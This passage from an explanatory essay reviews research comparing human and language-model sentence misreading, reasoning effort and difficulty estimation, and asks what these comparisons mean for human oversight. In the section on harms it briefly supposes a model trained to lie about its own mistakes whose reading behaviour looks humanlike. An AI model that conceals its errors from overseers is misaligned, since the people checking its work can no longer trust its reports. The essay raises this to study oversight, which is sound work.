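| Possible cause | Version that should reduce the errors |
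|---|---|
| The word order suggests the wrong structure | The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted |
| Deer are a plausible thing to hunt | While the man hunted the child ran into the woods |
| "Hunt" implies that something is hunted | While the boy washed the dog barked loudly |

People saw each word for less than half a second and couldn't go back. They answered 37.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 95.4% of simple ones such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" The results supported all three causes, and plausibility mattered more than word order. Many models showed the same pattern, and within each family, the larger models' difficulty rankings of individual sentences were closer to the human ranking. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%.

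But a "yes" may not be a misreading. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", and they count "yes" as wrong. When the noun was plausible, putting the clauses in the easy order helped people only slightly (p = 0.065). Many of the "yes" answers must therefore come from an ordinary inference about what men hunt.

The sentences with "washed" are a better test, because "the boy washed" without an object means that he washed himself. Word order had a much clearer effect with these sentences, in both people and models. The researchers also asked models to split each sentence into two. Almost all the models did this correctly more than 90% of the time with the easy order, and every model did worse with the garden-path order. So the misleading order does affect how models process the sentences, but it accounts for only some of the answers they share with people.

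*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), by the same researchers, compared 31 models with people on seven difficult structures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, and how GPT-5's score changed at the high setting.

| Example | People | GPT-5, low setting | Change at high setting |
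|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 13.3 | 32 | +55 points |
| The complex houses married soldiers | 18.5 | 45 | +36 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off | 29.7 | 45 | +47 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime | 41.7 | 65 | +29 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | 28.0 | 83 | −1 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat | 32.3 | 98 | 0 |
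| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain | 36.9 | 100 | −1 |

The first four are garden-path sentences. People do badly on all seven types, partly because answers that took longer than five seconds counted as wrong. At the low setting, GPT-5 has serious trouble only with the garden paths. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures strain working memory, which is larger in models, while a garden path requires the reader to discard an interpretation. They have not tested this explanation, and they point out that difficulty with the same structures doesn't mean people and models struggle in the same way.

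The easy versions raise a further doubt. GPT-5 did no better on easy versions such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" than on the garden-path versions, so the garden path probably didn't cause its errors on this type of sentence. People's accuracy was 13.3% on the garden-path versions and only 19.1% on the easy ones. On these sentences, people and GPT-5 may give the same wrong answer mainly because both rely on what usually happens when someone hunts, though the researchers don't draw this conclusion.

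The resemblance also depends on how strong the model is. In general, models did worse on the hard version than on the easy one, as people do, only if they were neither too weak nor too strong. The researchers call this range the sweet spot, and it differs from structure to structure. An overseer who learned to expect human errors from one model might therefore have to revise that expectation when a stronger model replaced it.

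In one comparison outside sentence reading, human difficulty was a poor guide to what models find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models four sets of exam questions that students had already answered. Of the US medical licensing exam questions in the hardest third for students, 70.4% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models. Models rarely struggled with questions that students found easy, and in each exam no more than 1.3% of the easiest third were missed by at least half the models.

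*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small models with 50 students at predicting the output of short programs. When the variables and functions had misleading names, the accuracy of the most experienced students rose from 40% to 56%, while the best model's fell from 64% to 52%. That group of students was small, so its rise may be due to chance. If it is real, a reviewer who expected the model to handle misleading names as experienced programmers do would overlook its errors.

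### How the resemblance could do harm

Even a perfect match with human reading would have a drawback, because people misread too and could miss the model's errors. Suppose a model misreads 10% of the clauses in a contract, and so does the person who checks its summary. If their errors are independent, both misread 1% of the clauses. If they misread the same clauses, that figure is 10%, and the person catches none of the model's errors. A checker whose errors differ from the model's is more useful, even though the model's errors then look stranger.

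This weakens the argument from foresight but doesn't defeat it. A person may misread a garden-path sentence at normal speed and still know that such sentences are easy to misread. That knowledge is enough to rewrite the sentence or have a second system check it, but it helps less with errors that nobody has catalogued.

Word-by-word difficulty also isn't directly related to goals or honesty. Two models with the same surprisals would fit reading times equally well, even if a developer had trained one to lie about its own mistakes. People who read the same way can also differ widely in their goals and honesty. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* expresses hope for humanlike cooperation, but a good fit to gaze durations is not evidence that a model would cooperate as humans do.

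The resemblance could also lead people to trust a model too much. Someone who hears that a model reads like a person may assume it has other human abilities, such as noticing when an instruction makes no sense. The overconfidence that Vafa and colleagues found suggests this danger is real, though they did not test the effect of calling a model humanlike. Jacovi and Goldberg's worry about plausible but unfaithful explanations also applies, since an overseer may accept a familiar account of a model's error without asking for an intervention that could refute it.

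### Whether a model needs to resemble the brain

If humanlike processing made models less capable, developers would have a reason to avoid it even if it helped oversight. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested whether it instead makes models more capable, by making models less like the brain. They used three small models (BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B) and fMRI recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio show.

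They added an output that predicts brain activity from the model's last layer, and trained each model on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}}$$

The first loss keeps the model good at predicting text. The second trains the new output to predict the recordings, but a gradient reversal layer flips the training signal before it reaches the rest of the model. The output gets better at finding information about brain activity in the model's states, while the rest of the model learns to remove that information. A control model had the same training with the brain images shuffled, which left no real relationship between the text and the recordings to remove.

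Merlin and Toneva then used probes on more than 200 datasets to test how much linguistic information the states contained. Overall, the brain-misaligned models did worse than the controls, and the difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it just missed significance with the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent for the radio stories, where the training had removed less brain alignment. Models trained to improve their predictions of brain activity beat the controls in every setting, but in some settings the original models, which had none of this training, outperformed them.

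The researchers conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but the evidence fits a more modest interpretation equally well. Brain activity during reading depends on what the words mean and how they fit together. A model whose states no longer predict that activity has probably lost information about meaning and syntax, so probes for either will do worse. The shuffled control did not have to lose any of this information. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of information about the text that is unrelated to the recordings.

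The experiment gives no sign that resembling the brain makes a small model less competent. For reading times, however, inverse scaling suggests a trade-off. *Model Connectomes* (2025) found the same pattern, with the best fit to reading times at about the 250th training iteration. Whether humanlikeness and competence conflict therefore depends on how one measures humanlikeness.

### Misreading under a double load

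Human limits on memory are another possible source of humanlike behaviour. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) mixed sums into sentences, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", and then asked models whether the bartender blended the cocktail. In the dual task, the model had to solve the sums as well as answer the question. One comparison task let it ignore the sums, and another had none.

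People under load tend to rely on what is plausible and so misread sentences like this one. In four of six sentence constructions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini were also less accurate on implausible sentences in the dual task than in a comparison task, although o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did about as badly when they could ignore the sums, so the jumbled text alone may have caused their errors.

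The human data show a similar pattern, but only 14 of the 33 participants met the criteria for analysis, and Emura and Sugawara considered that group too small for statistical tests. When these 14 had no sums to do, they answered correctly for 95% of plausible sentences and 92% of implausible ones. In the dual task, which added sums, the figures were 82% and 75%.

The researchers see the results as support for the view that humanlike comprehension arises from limited resources. It isn't clear which resource would be limited in a model, because a transformer applies the same layers to every token regardless of its other tasks. The researchers can't explain why GPT-4o showed the shift and GPT-4.1 didn't, and they warn that other prompts might change the outcome.

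In this experiment, more humanlike behaviour meant more misreadings, which no developer would want for their own sake. Humanlike limits aren't always harmful, since Thamma and Heilbron's models with fleeting memory learned grammar slightly better. The pattern could still be a useful warning for overseers. A model handling another task at the same time might replace an odd statement in a document with a more plausible one, and reviewers often need to see the odd statements. The experiment used only sums and sentences about cocktails, so this possibility would need a test with real documents.

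### From tested models to deployed ones

Most of the reading research uses models like GPT-2 and Pythia, which anyone can download and which only continue a text. The systems that most need oversight are trained for dialogue, reason at length before they answer, and act as agents over many steps. Outsiders usually can't inspect these systems.

The comparison with readers changes when a model writes out lengthy reasoning, because it can then quote the sentence and analyse it again, which it can't do in a single forward pass. This may be why GPT-5's accuracy on sentences like the one about the deer rose from 32% to 87% at the high reasoning setting. The surprisal of "remained" in one forward pass reveals little about a system that can reanalyse the sentence this way.

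Researchers have therefore started to compare the length of a model's reasoning with the time people take. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues found that reasoning models produced more tokens on problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, repeated the comparison with two open models on six kinds of problem and found correlations from 0.24 to 0.91. The models' effort setting made almost no difference to the match, which Hu and Wang take as a sign that the match arises in training.

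*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a match between human and model effort, even after controlling for problem length. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general correspondence between reasoning tokens and human response times.

These correlations have the same weakness as a good fit to reading times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) notes that systems that differ internally can still distribute their effort similarly if each adapts to the task. Reading the reasoning may not help either, since De Varda says it often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. Hu and Wang cite another finding that should worry an overseer. When developers train a smaller model to imitate a reasoning model's text, the reasoning looks much the same, but its average correlation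 with human response times falls from 0.64 to 0.34.

There is even less evidence about agents. Reading experiments end after a sentence or a story, while an agent can misread an instruction early on and base many later actions on the mistake. Agents also make choices that reveal something about their goals, and human reading data contain nothing comparable.

Closed systems limit which tests outsiders can run and how many models they can study. Without access to a model's internal states, outsiders can't apply a lens to them or patch them. They can still ask comprehension questions, as Amouyal and colleagues did with GPT-5, but the only closed models in the comparison of seven structures came from OpenAI.

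In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on the internal states of 60 models. For problems from a mathematics competition, the probes' estimates correlated at about 0.88 with human difficulty labels. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate the difficulty of exam questions, its ratings had an average correlation of only 0.34 with the students' results. The models and questions differ, so the gap isn't a fair measure of how much GPT-5 encodes about difficulty but leaves out of its ratings. Still, it suggests that the companies that hold the weights could learn things about human difficulty that outsiders can't get by asking, and that information could be useful for oversight.

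Researchers could test more directly whether humanlike models are easier to oversee. They could take two models with equal accuracy, one of which makes more humanlike errors, and ask people to predict which sentences each will misread. The same people would then check the models' summaries of documents that contain such sentences. If they predicted the humanlike model's errors better but missed more of them in the summaries, humanlikeness would help with one part of oversight and harm another.
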